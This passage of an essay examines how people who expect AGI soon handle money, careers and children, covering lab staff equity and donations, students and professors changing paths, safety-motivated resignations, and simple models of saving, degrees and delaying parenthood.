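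None of this requires a belief about AGI. Young parents who come into money usually buy houses. Buying a family home can make sense even for someone who expects the world to end in 2029, because it is useful in almost any other future and land should keep its value even if AI makes most goods cheap. As with working hours, nobody seems to have compared similar colleagues who expect AGI at different times.

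Wealth advisers also describe ordinary concerns. Two interviewed for WIRED's *Silicon Valley’s Elite Financial Advisers Say This Era of Wealth Is Different* tell technology clients to work out how much they need for financial independence before spending much, and not to rely on one company's shares. Some clients use "variable prepaid forwards", mainly to delay tax. A bank pays them now for shares they will hand over later. Staff can get cash this way without appearing to sell, so the figures for share sales may understate how much money they have taken out.

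Jacob Coxon made the clearest sacrifice when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of racing to build AI. He had worked there for four months, and his shares would have vested two months later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his resignation is among the hardest actions by lab employees to explain as self-interest.

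### Giving it away

Short timelines are a reason to give quickly. A charitable foundation that invests its money for 30 years is in the same position as a retirement saver, so under the opening assumptions each dollar it holds back is worth about 93 cents. Donors who want to reduce the risks of AI have a stronger reason, because their money has to take effect before the dangerous systems exist. Donors to global health also have a reason to hurry if they expect AI to cure most diseases later, since the people who would die in the meantime need help now.

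Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Fortune's (2026) report of the pledge focuses on Dario Amodei's worry about the concentration of wealth. He compared it with John D. Rockefeller's era, even though AI has not yet had most of its economic effect. That worry depends on how much AI will change the economy, but not on whether it does so in 2028 or 2040. The founders were also interested in charity long before they were rich. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which causes could do the most good.

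Ordinary staff also have a strong financial reason to give. Anthropic matches part of the equity that employees commit to charity, so a gift can do more good than the shares alone. Some OpenAI staff who had sold the maximum allowed in October 2025 put more shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them decide later which charities receive the money. Because the money can stay there for years, a large transfer may reflect generosity or tax planning and isn't evidence of urgency.

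In a comment on the LessWrong post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee gives another motive for giving up equity. They had seriously considered irrevocably committing all their equity to donations, or never taking possession of it, mainly to show that at least one employee had no financial stake in the company. They decided that the shares didn't affect their judgement much and that directing the money to good causes mattered more. Such a conflict of interest would exist however far away AGI was.

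The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and "really transformative promise", which should make AI donors act faster than earlier donors did. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, also expects them to act faster, though he profits from such funds. Soskis adds that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their money.

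Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety and global health whose founders were early Anthropic investors, is already spending faster. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". If new donors are about to pay for the best remaining projects, an older funder does more good by giving before they arrive, even if it thinks AGI is fifty years away.

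So far the donations have been small compared with the pledges. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals and is often named as a likely beneficiary, has received gifts of about $100,000 and $50,000 from Anthropic employees and is discussing gifts worth millions. After spring 2027, when most staff can sell or donate freely, it should be easier to see whether they give faster than newly rich people usually do. Grants made from donor-advised funds within a year or two would be much better evidence of short timelines than contributions to those funds.

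### If AGI comes late

Suppose a 30-year-old would normally save $10,000 a year until 65. At 5% after inflation, that comes to about $903,000.

| Choice | Savings at 65 | Yearly saving needed afterwards to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Save every year | $903,000 | $10,000 |
| Stop for three years | $753,000 | $12,000 |
| Stop for ten years | $477,000 | $18,900 |

A three-year pause in saving costs a sixth of the total, which someone who strongly expects AGI by 2029 might reasonably accept, but a ten-year pause costs nearly half. People can end up taking the longer pause without choosing it if they still expect AGI "in about three years" each time three years pass. Anyone who stops saving should therefore write down the date they will start again. They should also try not to get used to spending their whole income, since that makes it harder to restart and raises the amount they will need in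 old age.

People with the shortest timelines would often suffer less than others from being wrong. A lab employee with $10 million in shares could lose 90% of it and still have more before tax than the diligent saver has at 65. Musk's listeners have much less protection. Only 55% of American adults had saved enough to cover three months of expenses, according to a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites.

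The most exposed lab employees are probably recent recruits who received their shares at a high price, especially if they used them to buy a house. San Francisco's median house price was $2.39 million in October 2026, up 29% in a year. If AGI came late and investors lost patience, these employees could lose their jobs and most of their savings at the same time, and still owe the mortgage.

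## Choosing, changing and leaving jobs

A doctorate takes years of effort, and its benefits come over the following decades. If AGI is near, such long-term investments are less valuable and work with an immediate effect is more valuable. Some students, professors and lab employees have changed their career plans for this reason. Others have made the same changes for money, computing power or a better position, and most of the reasons people give in public don't include a date for AGI.

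### What a five-year degree is worth

Suppose a five-year degree becomes worthless if AGI arrives before the student finishes. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median arrival date is *n* years away, the probability that the student finishes first is 0.5^(5/*n*). That probability is 31% for a median three years away and 71% for a median ten years away.

Those figures understate the gap, because the benefits of a degree come after graduation. With a three-year median, someone who starts work today can expect to work for an average of 4.3 years before AGI. The average is longer than the median because AGI might come very late. Someone who first studies for five years can expect only 1.4 years of work before AGI.

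| | Median 3 years away | Median 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the degree still counts on completion | 31% | 71% |
| Average years of work before AGI, starting now | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Average years of work before AGI, after the degree | 1.4 | 10.2 |
| How much more useful the degree must make each later year to break even | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| The same, if study is half as useful as a job | 2.1 times | 1.2 times |

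The last row matters most for doctorates, because doctoral students do research, and some of it is as good as what they would have done in a job. Studying also brings contacts, such as a supervisor or co-author, who can help a student find a job long before graduation. But a stipend is usually much smaller than an industry salary, and the lost income matters more to someone who expects few earning years.

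The forecast date may be wrong. Someone who thinks the three-year and ten-year medians are equally plausible would put the chance that the degree still has value at 51%. AGI may also not make the degree worthless. If the degree would keep its value in half of the futures where AGI comes first, the 31% chance under the three-year median rises to 66%.

Students can also reconsider every year. A student with one year left has a 79% chance of finishing before AGI, even if the median forecast for its arrival is three years away. A short timeline is therefore a much better reason to turn down a doctorate than to abandon one that is nearly complete. The choice also depends on the career, since AI labs hire many researchers without doctorates but universities rarely hire professors without one.

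### Students who left

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023 and left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate". She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return to MIT. Landymore relays her account from Forbes in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. Adam Kaufman left his physics and computer science degree at Harvard to work full-time at Redwood Research on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI.

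Nikola Jurkovic, the Harvard graduate who polled METR's staff, told Forbes that if AI is about to automate your career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". That calculation holds only if college does nothing to improve the working years that remain. In the summer of 2025 he thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. Gary Marcus replied that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely".

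Blair's reason was different, because she expected AGI to kill people, not just take their jobs. That is a reason to leave university only for someone who also thinks they can reduce the danger, since someone who expects to live three more years might otherwise be happy to remain a student. Blair and Kaufman both went to organisations trying to reduce it.

The blog post *No Fate But What We Make* calls this a "rare dropout wave", but names only these two students. It also reports that half of Harvard's undergraduates consider the risk of extinction from AI as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war. Harvard has roughly 7,000 undergraduates, so if 1% of the worried half had left, there would be about 35 cases like Kaufman's. Very few students seem to leave because of this worry. Landymore notes that many others were dropping out to join AI start-ups, which ambition is enough to explain.

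### Young mathematicians

A survey outside the AI field shows how people can lose faith in a slow career without forecasting AGI. In autumn 2026, three graduate students in MIT's mathematics department wrote a questionnaire for their fellow students because they wanted to write to the department about the problems AI was causing. It spread to nearly 60 institutions and received 268 anonymous responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

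About 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, and 9% said they had become more likely to. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent academic job, 7% expected it to make it easier, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. Romero also reports that 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six would be "very happy".

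DeepTech's headline describes the 70% as graduate students who have started to think about quitting. But the question asked only about the direction of change, so the 70% would include someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90%. People upset about AI were also more likely to pass the questionnaire on and fill it in. Romero reads the results as a sign that the field is dying but concedes that respondents may not do what they now expect.

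The mathematicians answered before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so their mood may have darkened since. They were reacting to what AI could already do in their field and to a job market they expected to get worse. A mathematician who thinks AGI is thirty years away could have given the same answers. About 17% were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, many of them on student stipends. DeepTech attributes such spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

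### Professors who joined labs

Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced straight afterwards that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, reports that Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks an AI lab is the best place to work on it.

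Neither reason includes a date, but Tsimerman had already acted on doubts about the future. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he had stopped taking graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he couldn't be sure what would become of mathematics. This is the supervisor's side of the decision about the five-year degree. He is also on leave from the University of Toronto, so he can go back if he turns out to be wrong.

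Other academics have also joined labs without giving up their university jobs. The economist Anton Korinek joined Anthropic's research institute on leave from his university, according to Anthropic, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Leave suits people who are unsure about timelines, because they lose little if AGI comes late. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who went to labs on sabbatical to stay in industry.

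Gonzalez said that if he had industry's computing resources, he would find it very hard to return to a university and supervise students with hardly any equipment. His explanation doesn't involve AGI. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张), which relays reporting by The Information, says computing power has driven such moves since professors began leaving for companies like Google about 15 years ago. Departures rose sharply in 2026. Stanford's Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July. Expecting AGI sooner might have hurried some of them, but the labs' growing advantage in computing would have drawn professors away anyway.

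### Choosing safety work because time is short

Some people mention time when they change jobs. When Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic in February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, he wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it", VKTR reports. He was already doing safety research, so urgency explains his work on safety better than his move to OpenAI. He gave no year, and "not much time" could mean two years or ten.

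Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, spent years building effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought its members could switch to whichever problem later proved most pressing. As he came to expect AGI sooner, he gradually decided it was better to work on AI directly. Recruiting people who will later choose a cause takes years to have an effect, so, like a doctorate, it is less valuable if AGI is near.

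In 2025, the charity 80,000 Hours shifted its strategy to focus on AGI. It said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and asked readers to consider whether their own careers should change too.

An outsider could easily misread Nicholas Carlini's job change as a response to short timelines. He left Google DeepMind in 2025 to spend a year working on safety and security at Anthropic. In his own account, he says he had complaints about how DeepMind's leadership supported security and privacy research. He didn't know what he would do after the year.

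### Jacob Coxon and others who left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic four months before he quit. In seven posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger, but that their belief that no rival would be as careful locked them into a race to be first. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he urged other lab researchers to "consider what the next few years will actually feel like".

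Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, told The Wall Street Journal that some of the most aggressive timelines already looked plausible and that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. He also said that people inside the labs now commonly talked of "crunch time" and the "endgame".

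On that forecast, staying another two months until his shares vested would have used up about an eighth of the time left. But leaving early also made him more believable, which would have been useful to him even if he expected AGI in 2040. He told Axios that because he left before any of his equity vested, he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

A column in Fortune (2026) objected that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and proposed no legislation. The complaint is fair to the extent that he accused the companies of already acting irresponsibly. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Emails and screenshots couldn't prove a forecast like that. He could have said more about what he had seen that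 made the early dates plausible, though confidentiality may have limited him.

Several colleagues agreed with much of what Coxon said and stayed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) notes that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and then published a plan to keep building. So a short timeline doesn't determine whether someone should leave a lab. Amodei and Coxon both think the danger is close, but they disagree about whether a careful company improves the outcome by continuing to compete. Tsimerman had joined OpenAI weeks earlier because of a fear much like Coxon's.

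Earlier resignations are weaker evidence about timing. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that "the world is in peril", but he attributed this to a series of connected crises as well as AI. NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* reports that he wanted to pursue poetry and "courageous speech". He did write that humanity seemed to be "approaching a threshold", where its wisdom must grow as fast as its power. Two other Anthropic researchers, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, left around the same time and said only that they wanted to start something new.

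The public was far more receptive by the time Coxon resigned. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, AI was mostly "a story of astonishment", as Fortune (2026) puts it. Coxon's thread got 169 million views within days, which was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's thread got when he resigned from OpenAI, by paddo's calculation.

### How much pay and prestige explain

Pay and resources are enough to explain most of the professors' moves, since a lab offers far more computing power than a university and shares that can make an employee rich. Prestige is a less convincing motive for Tsimerman, who had just won the highest honour in his field. The mathematician Peter Woit suggested instead that AI has changed how the game is played for a competitive person. Tsimerman's earlier paper on extinction makes his own explanation believable, but a lab would have been attractive to him anyway.

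Working at a safety non-profit usually means accepting lower pay. Todd points out that METR needs technical staff who could earn "huge salaries" making AI more capable. An experienced engineer who chooses METR over a lab is therefore making a financial sacrifice, but might do so out of concern about AI regardless of when they expect AGI. Blair and Kaufman's sacrifice is harder to see because they were students with no salary to lose, but they risked the value of a degree from MIT or Harvard.

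Scandinaro's new job was senior, so ambition could explain his move as well as urgency could. Coxon gave up shares but became famous. Gizmodo mocked his "media tour" and noted that he had given the Journal an exclusive before he posted. Coxon clearly wanted attention for his warning, but he had little reason to expect anything like the fame he got, since Leike's thread had drawn only about six million views.

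The reasons people give for changing jobs would be more informative if researchers collected them before the move. A lab could ask everyone it offers a job, including those who decline, when they expect AGI and whether they would make the same choice if AGI were twenty years further off.

### Career advice for short timelines

80,000 Hours takes its name from the number of working hours in a typical career. Todd's interviewer mentioned a joke that his new book of the same name should be called "8,000 Hours", which is about four years of full-time work. His own advice, given in May 2026, is less extreme. He plans around three scenarios:

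- The labs are right and get an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, with AGI following between about 2028 and 2030.
- Shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

One argument for acting as though AGI were certain to arrive soon is that an early arrival would be the most dangerous. The world would have had the least time to prepare, so each person's help would count for more. Someone who is wrong about the date can usually find other useful work later.

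Todd counters that a first-year student can do very little by 2029, but after ten years of working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much. He concludes that most people should aim for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario. In his view, young people should lean towards the second scenario, while established professionals can concentrate on the first because they have less to gain from further training.

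Suppose a student thinks the first scenario is 50% likely and the second 30%, and that help counts three times as much in the first. If they start work now, they contribute one unit in the first scenario and, with the experience they gain, three in the second. If they train first, they contribute nothing in the first and ten in the second. Training first has the higher expected value, 3.0 against 2.4. If they put the first scenario at 70% and the second at 20%, starting now has the higher value, 2.7 against 2.0. A moderate change in the forecast therefore reverses the decision, and forecasts in 2026 have often changed by that much within a few months.

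For people who want to switch, Todd describes a route that can take only months. They take a short course on the field, talk to people at organisations they might join, and ask what would put them in the best position for a job there three months later. Then they apply for jobs and fellowships while producing work that employers can see. Many of the jobs aren't technical. Safety organisations told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people in operations, meaning management, hiring and accounting. Todd admits that competition for many of these jobs is fierce. He suggests that people who don't get an offer spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or donate money.

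### The case against hurrying

Burnout is the most immediate objection. A plan to work at full intensity for three years goes badly wrong if AGI takes ten, and Nathan Lambert's account of failing to notice technical dead ends when exhausted suggests that it may not work well even for three. Doctorates are tiring too, since students often work alone for months before they find out whether a project has succeeded. A job with more support may therefore be easier to sustain and produce results sooner.

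Hurrying also makes it harder to change careers later. Someone who leaves university at 20 for an AI safety job has skills suited to one small field, and its funding could shrink if AGI came to seem further away. Employers may rely more on degrees as AI improves, because applicants can use AI to pass the tests that would otherwise be used to judge them. People can limit this risk by taking leave, as Tsimerman did, or by choosing a fellowship that lasts a few months.

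Critics can also point out that similar advice was already presented as urgent years ago. Todd recalls that 80,000 Hours issued a small call to action in 2015 or 2016, around the time OpenAI was founded and DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AGI didn't arrive in the next few years, and anyone who had dropped a long-term plan because they expected it to would have been wrong about the date.

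Todd draws the opposite lesson. He almost wishes he had followed that advice himself, because many people who did now hold senior positions in safety research, non-profits and government. But he is recalling the successes, and people who moved early and then drifted away would be harder to notice. Those who succeeded also had about ten years to build experience in the right field. Their success is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't show that planning as though only three years remained would have helped.

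## Deciding whether and when to have children

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many frontier lab employees have delayed or decided against having children because they expect AGI soon. The public evidence from inside the labs consists of a few leaders' remarks in interviews. People who share the belief but work elsewhere, mostly in AI safety, have written far more, so the arguments are much better documented than people's actual decisions. Even a count of childless employees would be weak evidence of this effect, because lab staff tend to be young, many work very long hours, and San Francisco has unusually few children for an American city.

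### Who has had children and who is waiting

For the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, the directors Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell asked AI company leaders whether it was still safe to have children. Yoonseo Lee of the Korean news site DigitalToday reports that the leaders largely answered yes. Altman said he stayed up every night reading books about raising a child. He wasn't worried about children growing up with AI, though he said they would "never be smarter than an AI" in raw IQ (*The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*).

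Altman's actions are better evidence than anything he might tell a film crew, since the head of an AI company could hardly say on camera that his industry had made parenthood unsafe. He became a father in 2025, and that same year he said AGI would probably arrive before January 2029. The short timeline evidently didn't deter him, but he also seems to expect AGI to go fairly well, which probably matters more to this decision than the date. Hassabis's case isn't informative because he had his first child at about 29, several years before he co-founded DeepMind, according to a comment on *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*, a LessWrong forum discussion.

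Tech Times UK's *Meta's AI Boss Is Putting off Parenthood* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, is waiting to have children until brain–computer interfaces like Neuralink's are ready, because young children's brains adapt most easily and might gain the most from such a device. His plan depends on a forecast about implants and would make just as much sense if AGI were decades away. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, by contrast, cited the danger of AI when he urged prospective parents in 2023 to wait until it was under better control, according to the OECD's *AI Expert Mo Gawdat Warns Against Having Children Due to AI Risks* (2023). He had already left the company by then, and he was advising other people rather than describing a decision of his own.

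No report seems to describe a lab employee freezing eggs because of AGI. The nearest case is Aella, a sex worker and researcher well known among people who worry about AI, who told the journalist Rob Price that she was freezing as many eggs as she could, "for fun" (Business Insider, reprinted in Chinese by 不懂经, 2026, in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*). She was also spending her savings on the assumption that everyone would die, so it's hard to interpret the egg freezing as a plan to have a family.

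The clearest reports of people delaying children because of AGI come from online discussions among people concerned about AI. One parent wrote that they had put a second child on hold indefinitely in 2020, when their AGI timeline suddenly shortened, although both partners wanted one. Another stopped at one child after raising their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 from 30% to over 70%. The two comments are similar, and the same person may have written both. By contrast, someone who had worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for about four years and counted themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters anywhere was about to become a parent.

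These cases are too few to show which choice is more common. Some estate agents expect newly rich Anthropic staff to buy larger houses in family neighbourhoods. These agents may have seen more evidence of what lab employees intend than anyone who has written on the subject.

### Whether to start a life that may be short

Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, belongs to the effective altruism movement, and her husband works on biosecurity and pandemic detection. *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Futureproofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025) describes the couple's growing concern about how their children will fare. But in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (Wise, 2024), she argues that a reasonably happy life is better than no life at all, even if it is cut short. She thinks most children have a pretty good time from about the age of one, so another five, ten or twenty years would be well worth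 having. When she asked her older children, they said they were glad to be alive even if humanity didn't last much longer.

Nikola Jurkovic, who polled METR's staff about AGI, had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's but now thinks he probably won't get to. In *Mourning a life without AI* (Jurkovic), he puts the chance that advanced AI kills everyone within 20 years at more than half. He told a reader that by having a family he meant raising children from birth to 18.

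His forecast is a stronger reason to doubt that a parent will see a child grow up than to decide against having one. If the chance of extinction within 20 years is 50%, and the risk is the same every year, a child born today can expect about 13 of the 18 years of childhood (20 ÷ ln 2 × (1 − 0.5^0.9) ≈ 13.4). For someone who agrees with Wise, those 13 years are a large benefit. If Jurkovic is right, a parent who mainly wants to raise a child to adulthood has less than an even chance of succeeding.

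One of Jurkovic's readers thought it wrong to create a life that you fully expect to end early, and wrote that no one sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. Another reader answered that they would still want their parents to have had them, even if their parents had known they would die at ten. The two disagree about whether good years can outweigh the harm of missing most of adulthood, which no forecast can settle. The cancer example also assumes that the early death is certain, and hardly anyone is that certain about AI.

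Others pointed out that around half of all children once died before 15, and that few people think their parents were wrong to have them. But those deaths were mostly independent, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill a whole family at once. Parents of four children who each had a 50% chance of growing up could be 94% confident that at least one would (1 − 0.5⁴). Parents who see a 50% chance of extinction would put that chance at only 50%, however many children they had. This weakens the comparison for parents, but not for each child, whose odds are the same in both cases.

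Some of the argument is about forecasts rather than ethics. A reader who works in AI told Jurkovic that he had a better than 90% chance of raising a family in a fairly normal way, but she put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%. She also thought that even a fairly high risk, if below 50%, shouldn't stop him, a claim more useful to people who share his timeline.

Wise acknowledges that the weak point in her argument is her assumption that the worst outcome is death. Someone who fears that AI would keep people alive and suffering can't rely on her argument. She finds that possibility very hard to think about, and advises anyone who is undecided to think about it more than she has.

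A cruder argument on LessWrong is that having children has no downside, because if AI goes well, it was a good decision, and if everyone dies, it made no difference. This ignores the years before either outcome, when parents may fear for a child's life as well as their own. It also ignores the interests of the child, who might not want to die.

### Time taken from urgent work

The writer Nadia Asparouhova recounts that some effective altruists have long argued that children aren't "cost-effective", because the time and money could relieve more suffering elsewhere. A short timeline strengthens this argument for anyone working on AI safety. If the chance of AGI arriving is constant from year to year and the median is three years away, a parent who works a quarter less for two years gives up 9% of the work they could otherwise expect to do before AGI. If the median is ten years away, they give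 up 3%.

A researcher whom Price calls Henry has sworn off dating to concentrate on his work at a small AI safety lab in the Bay Area. He also gives a third of his income to safety charities. He sees about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years.

Wise thinks it is fine for people to make big personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers, and equally fine to put the work first. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. But she thinks it would be corrosive if giving up children became a way to show dedication. Her compromise is to spend a lot on childcare, which the labs' employees can afford more easily than most. A 9% loss is also about the same as working four and a half days a week instead of five, and few people would see that as a lack of dedication.

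Partners may not lose equal amounts of work to parenthood. An alignment researcher who hoped to become a father wrote that he normally wanted to do at least half the housework, but wondered whether his partner should take on more during a "crunch time" before AGI. He compared this to the start of a pandemic in a household where one parent runs a biosecurity organisation. He also worried that this would in effect treat his career as more important than hers. His comparison works best for an emergency with an end date. If AGI keeps seeming two years away, a temporary arrangement could last throughout a child's early life.

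A little evidence suggests that people can combine demanding careers with children. A reader of the discussion between Anna Salamon and Oliver Habryka looked up Forbes's 2020 list of the most powerful women and found that 26% had no children, against a comparison figure of 15%. Another reader found the small gap encouraging. But the list includes only women who succeeded, so it leaves out those whose careers stalled when they became mothers. The count also covers whole careers, whereas people with short timelines are worried about the next few years.

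### The hard years come first

Parents in these discussions often describe children as an investment, with lost sleep and hard work at first and growing rewards later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who was about to become a parent thought this was a sound reason for some people to hold off on having children. They wrote that someone who assigns a high probability to disaster within two years shouldn't spend those years pregnant or caring for an infant.

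This can be tested with a simple model. Suppose each of the first two years after a birth makes a parent worse off by as much as each later year makes them better off, and the yearly chance of disaster is constant. The good years then outweigh the bad ones, on average, if the median date for disaster (when its cumulative chance reaches 50%) is more than two years after the birth. If the hard years are twice as bad as the later ones are good, the median date has to be more than about three and a half years after the birth.

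The relevant date is when a catastrophe would happen, not when AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in three years and gives it a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would pass either test. So the argument justifies delaying children only for people who think a catastrophe is both very soon and highly likely, or who would find the early years of parenting exceptionally hard.

Some parents dispute that the rewards come late. Before she had children, one mother had assumed that having a child wouldn't be worth it if the world ended within a few years of the birth. A month after her first was born, she suddenly felt that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. She was expecting her second when she wrote this. Parents who feel otherwise a month after a birth may be less inclined to say so in public.

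### What waiting would teach

A couple might wait because they expect to know more soon. At a constant hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives within two years is 37% if the median is three years away and 13% if it is ten. So even a couple with a three-year median will probably still be waiting after two years, and their median will still be three years away. They may then wait again for the same reason.

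Fertility declines while people wait to have children. Leridon (2004), in *Can assisted reproduction technology compensate for the natural decline in fertility with age?*, used a simulation to estimate women's chances of a pregnancy that leads to a birth within four years, without treatment. The chance was 91% for women who start trying at 30, 84% at 35 and 64% at 40. If it falls in a straight line between those ages, waiting two years reduces it by about 3 percentage points for a woman of 30 and 8 points for a woman of 35.

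To compare the two, suppose a couple would regret having a child if AGI arrived during those two years and went badly, and would equally regret never being able to have one. Suppose also that fertility matters only if AGI hasn't arrived, since they expect a good AGI to solve infertility. For a woman of 35 with a three-year median forecast, the chance that AGI arrives within the two years is 37%, and the chance that it doesn't is 63%. Waiting then raises her chance of never being able to have a child by 5 percentage points (0.63 × 8). It is worthwhile if AGI arriving in those two years would have at least a 14% chance of going badly (5 ÷ 37).

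| | Median 3 years away | Median 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AGI arrives during a two-year wait | 37% | 13% |
| Chance that AGI still hasn't arrived after six years | 25% | 66% |
| Share of arrivals that must go badly to justify waiting two years, from age 30 | 5% | 19% |
| The same, from age 35 | 14% | 54% |

Waiting therefore looks reasonable for a 30-year-old who expects AGI soon and fears it, but not for a 35-year-old who expects it in ten years. The numbers depend heavily on how the couple weighs the two regrets. Someone who fully accepts Wise's argument wouldn't regret the child even if AGI went badly, so for them this kind of waiting has a downside and no benefit. One of Jurkovic's readers, by contrast, looks forward to having children after AGI, when the world might be safe, and would hate to feel helpless to protect a baby before then.

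A couple waiting for AGI might also not recognise it when it arrives. OpenAI's president and the ARC Prize Foundation disagreed in September 2026 about whether the same model was AGI. The couple would do better to choose something observable, such as whether OpenAI has a working automated researcher by March 2028, and to decide beforehand what each answer would change. If they would keep waiting either way, they have in effect decided not to have a child and should probably discuss that instead.

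Freezing eggs lets women delay having children with less risk of losing the chance. *The optimal age to freeze eggs is 19*, a post on LessWrong, argues that eggs age much faster than the uterus, so freezing them can extend a woman's fertility by well over a decade, into her 50s. But few women are deciding at 19, the age it recommends, whether to have a baby before AGI. Frozen eggs also don't guarantee a birth, and pregnancy becomes riskier with age. They are useful only if society stays stable enough for a clinic to keep them frozen.

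### Lessons from worry about climate change

One parent on LessWrong thought that people who avoid having children because of AI were having the same emotional reaction as those who avoid it because of climate change. Researchers have studied climate worries for years and found that people who say they have them don't necessarily have fewer children.

*Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman, Marks et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Most were years away from the decision, and people who are hesitant can still become parents.

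In *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children* (2024), the Pew Research Center reported on childless Americans under 50 who thought they were unlikely ever to have children. Concern about the environment was a major reason for 26% of them, but 57% said they just didn't want to. Respondents could give several reasons, so some of the 26% might have stayed childless even without that concern.

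*Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) tracked births among British adults who had no children at the start. Those committed to a green lifestyle were less likely to have a child later, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education and marital status. Births are much better evidence than stated intentions, but the result doesn't prove that environmental worry was the cause, because people drawn to a green lifestyle may have wanted fewer children anyway.

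There are no equivalent studies for AI, only comments from people who chose to write them. The climate results suggest that some people who say AI has put them off having children would have had few or none anyway, but also that the worry may have a real effect on others. A study of lab staff would have to run for longer than a few years, because, unlike people worried about climate change, someone who expects AGI by 2029 has a date to wait for and can postpone a child until 2030 and still have one. A researcher who counted births in 2028 would mistake that delay for a decision against children.

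### School, AI and money for children

Parents who expect AGI soon mostly seem to raise their children much as other parents do. Wise compares ordinary schooling to training a child as a blacksmith in 1750, when factories were coming, but adds that it would have been premature to stop teaching the trade then, because factories took a long time to replace it. Her children go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She has made smaller changes, such as hugging them more and travelling more, even when travel means missing lessons. These choices would also be good if AGI came late.

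She has given less thought to careers, though she wouldn't be surprised if childcare is one of the last human jobs. A friend suggested that children shouldn't build their self-image around a future career. One of her readers plans to teach his children to build and repair things because he expects manual skills to keep their value longest. He may be right that those jobs will be among the last to disappear, but a child now in primary school won't start work until the late 2030s, and by then robots may be able to do repairs such as mending a roof.

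Parents disagree more about how much AI their children should use. Some of Wise's acquaintances encourage it so that their children will be "AI-native". Another parent's eight-year-old uses ChatGPT as a tutor for maths and English and loves it. Wise keeps her children away from it for now because she thinks the risk of a child falling in love with an AI, or getting into some other strange state of mind, outweighs the benefit. Altman relies on ChatGPT as a parent, and said on an American chat show in 2025 that he couldn't imagine working out how to raise a newborn without it. Mullally (2026), in *No, you don't need AI to read your child a bedtime story*, found this self-satisfied.

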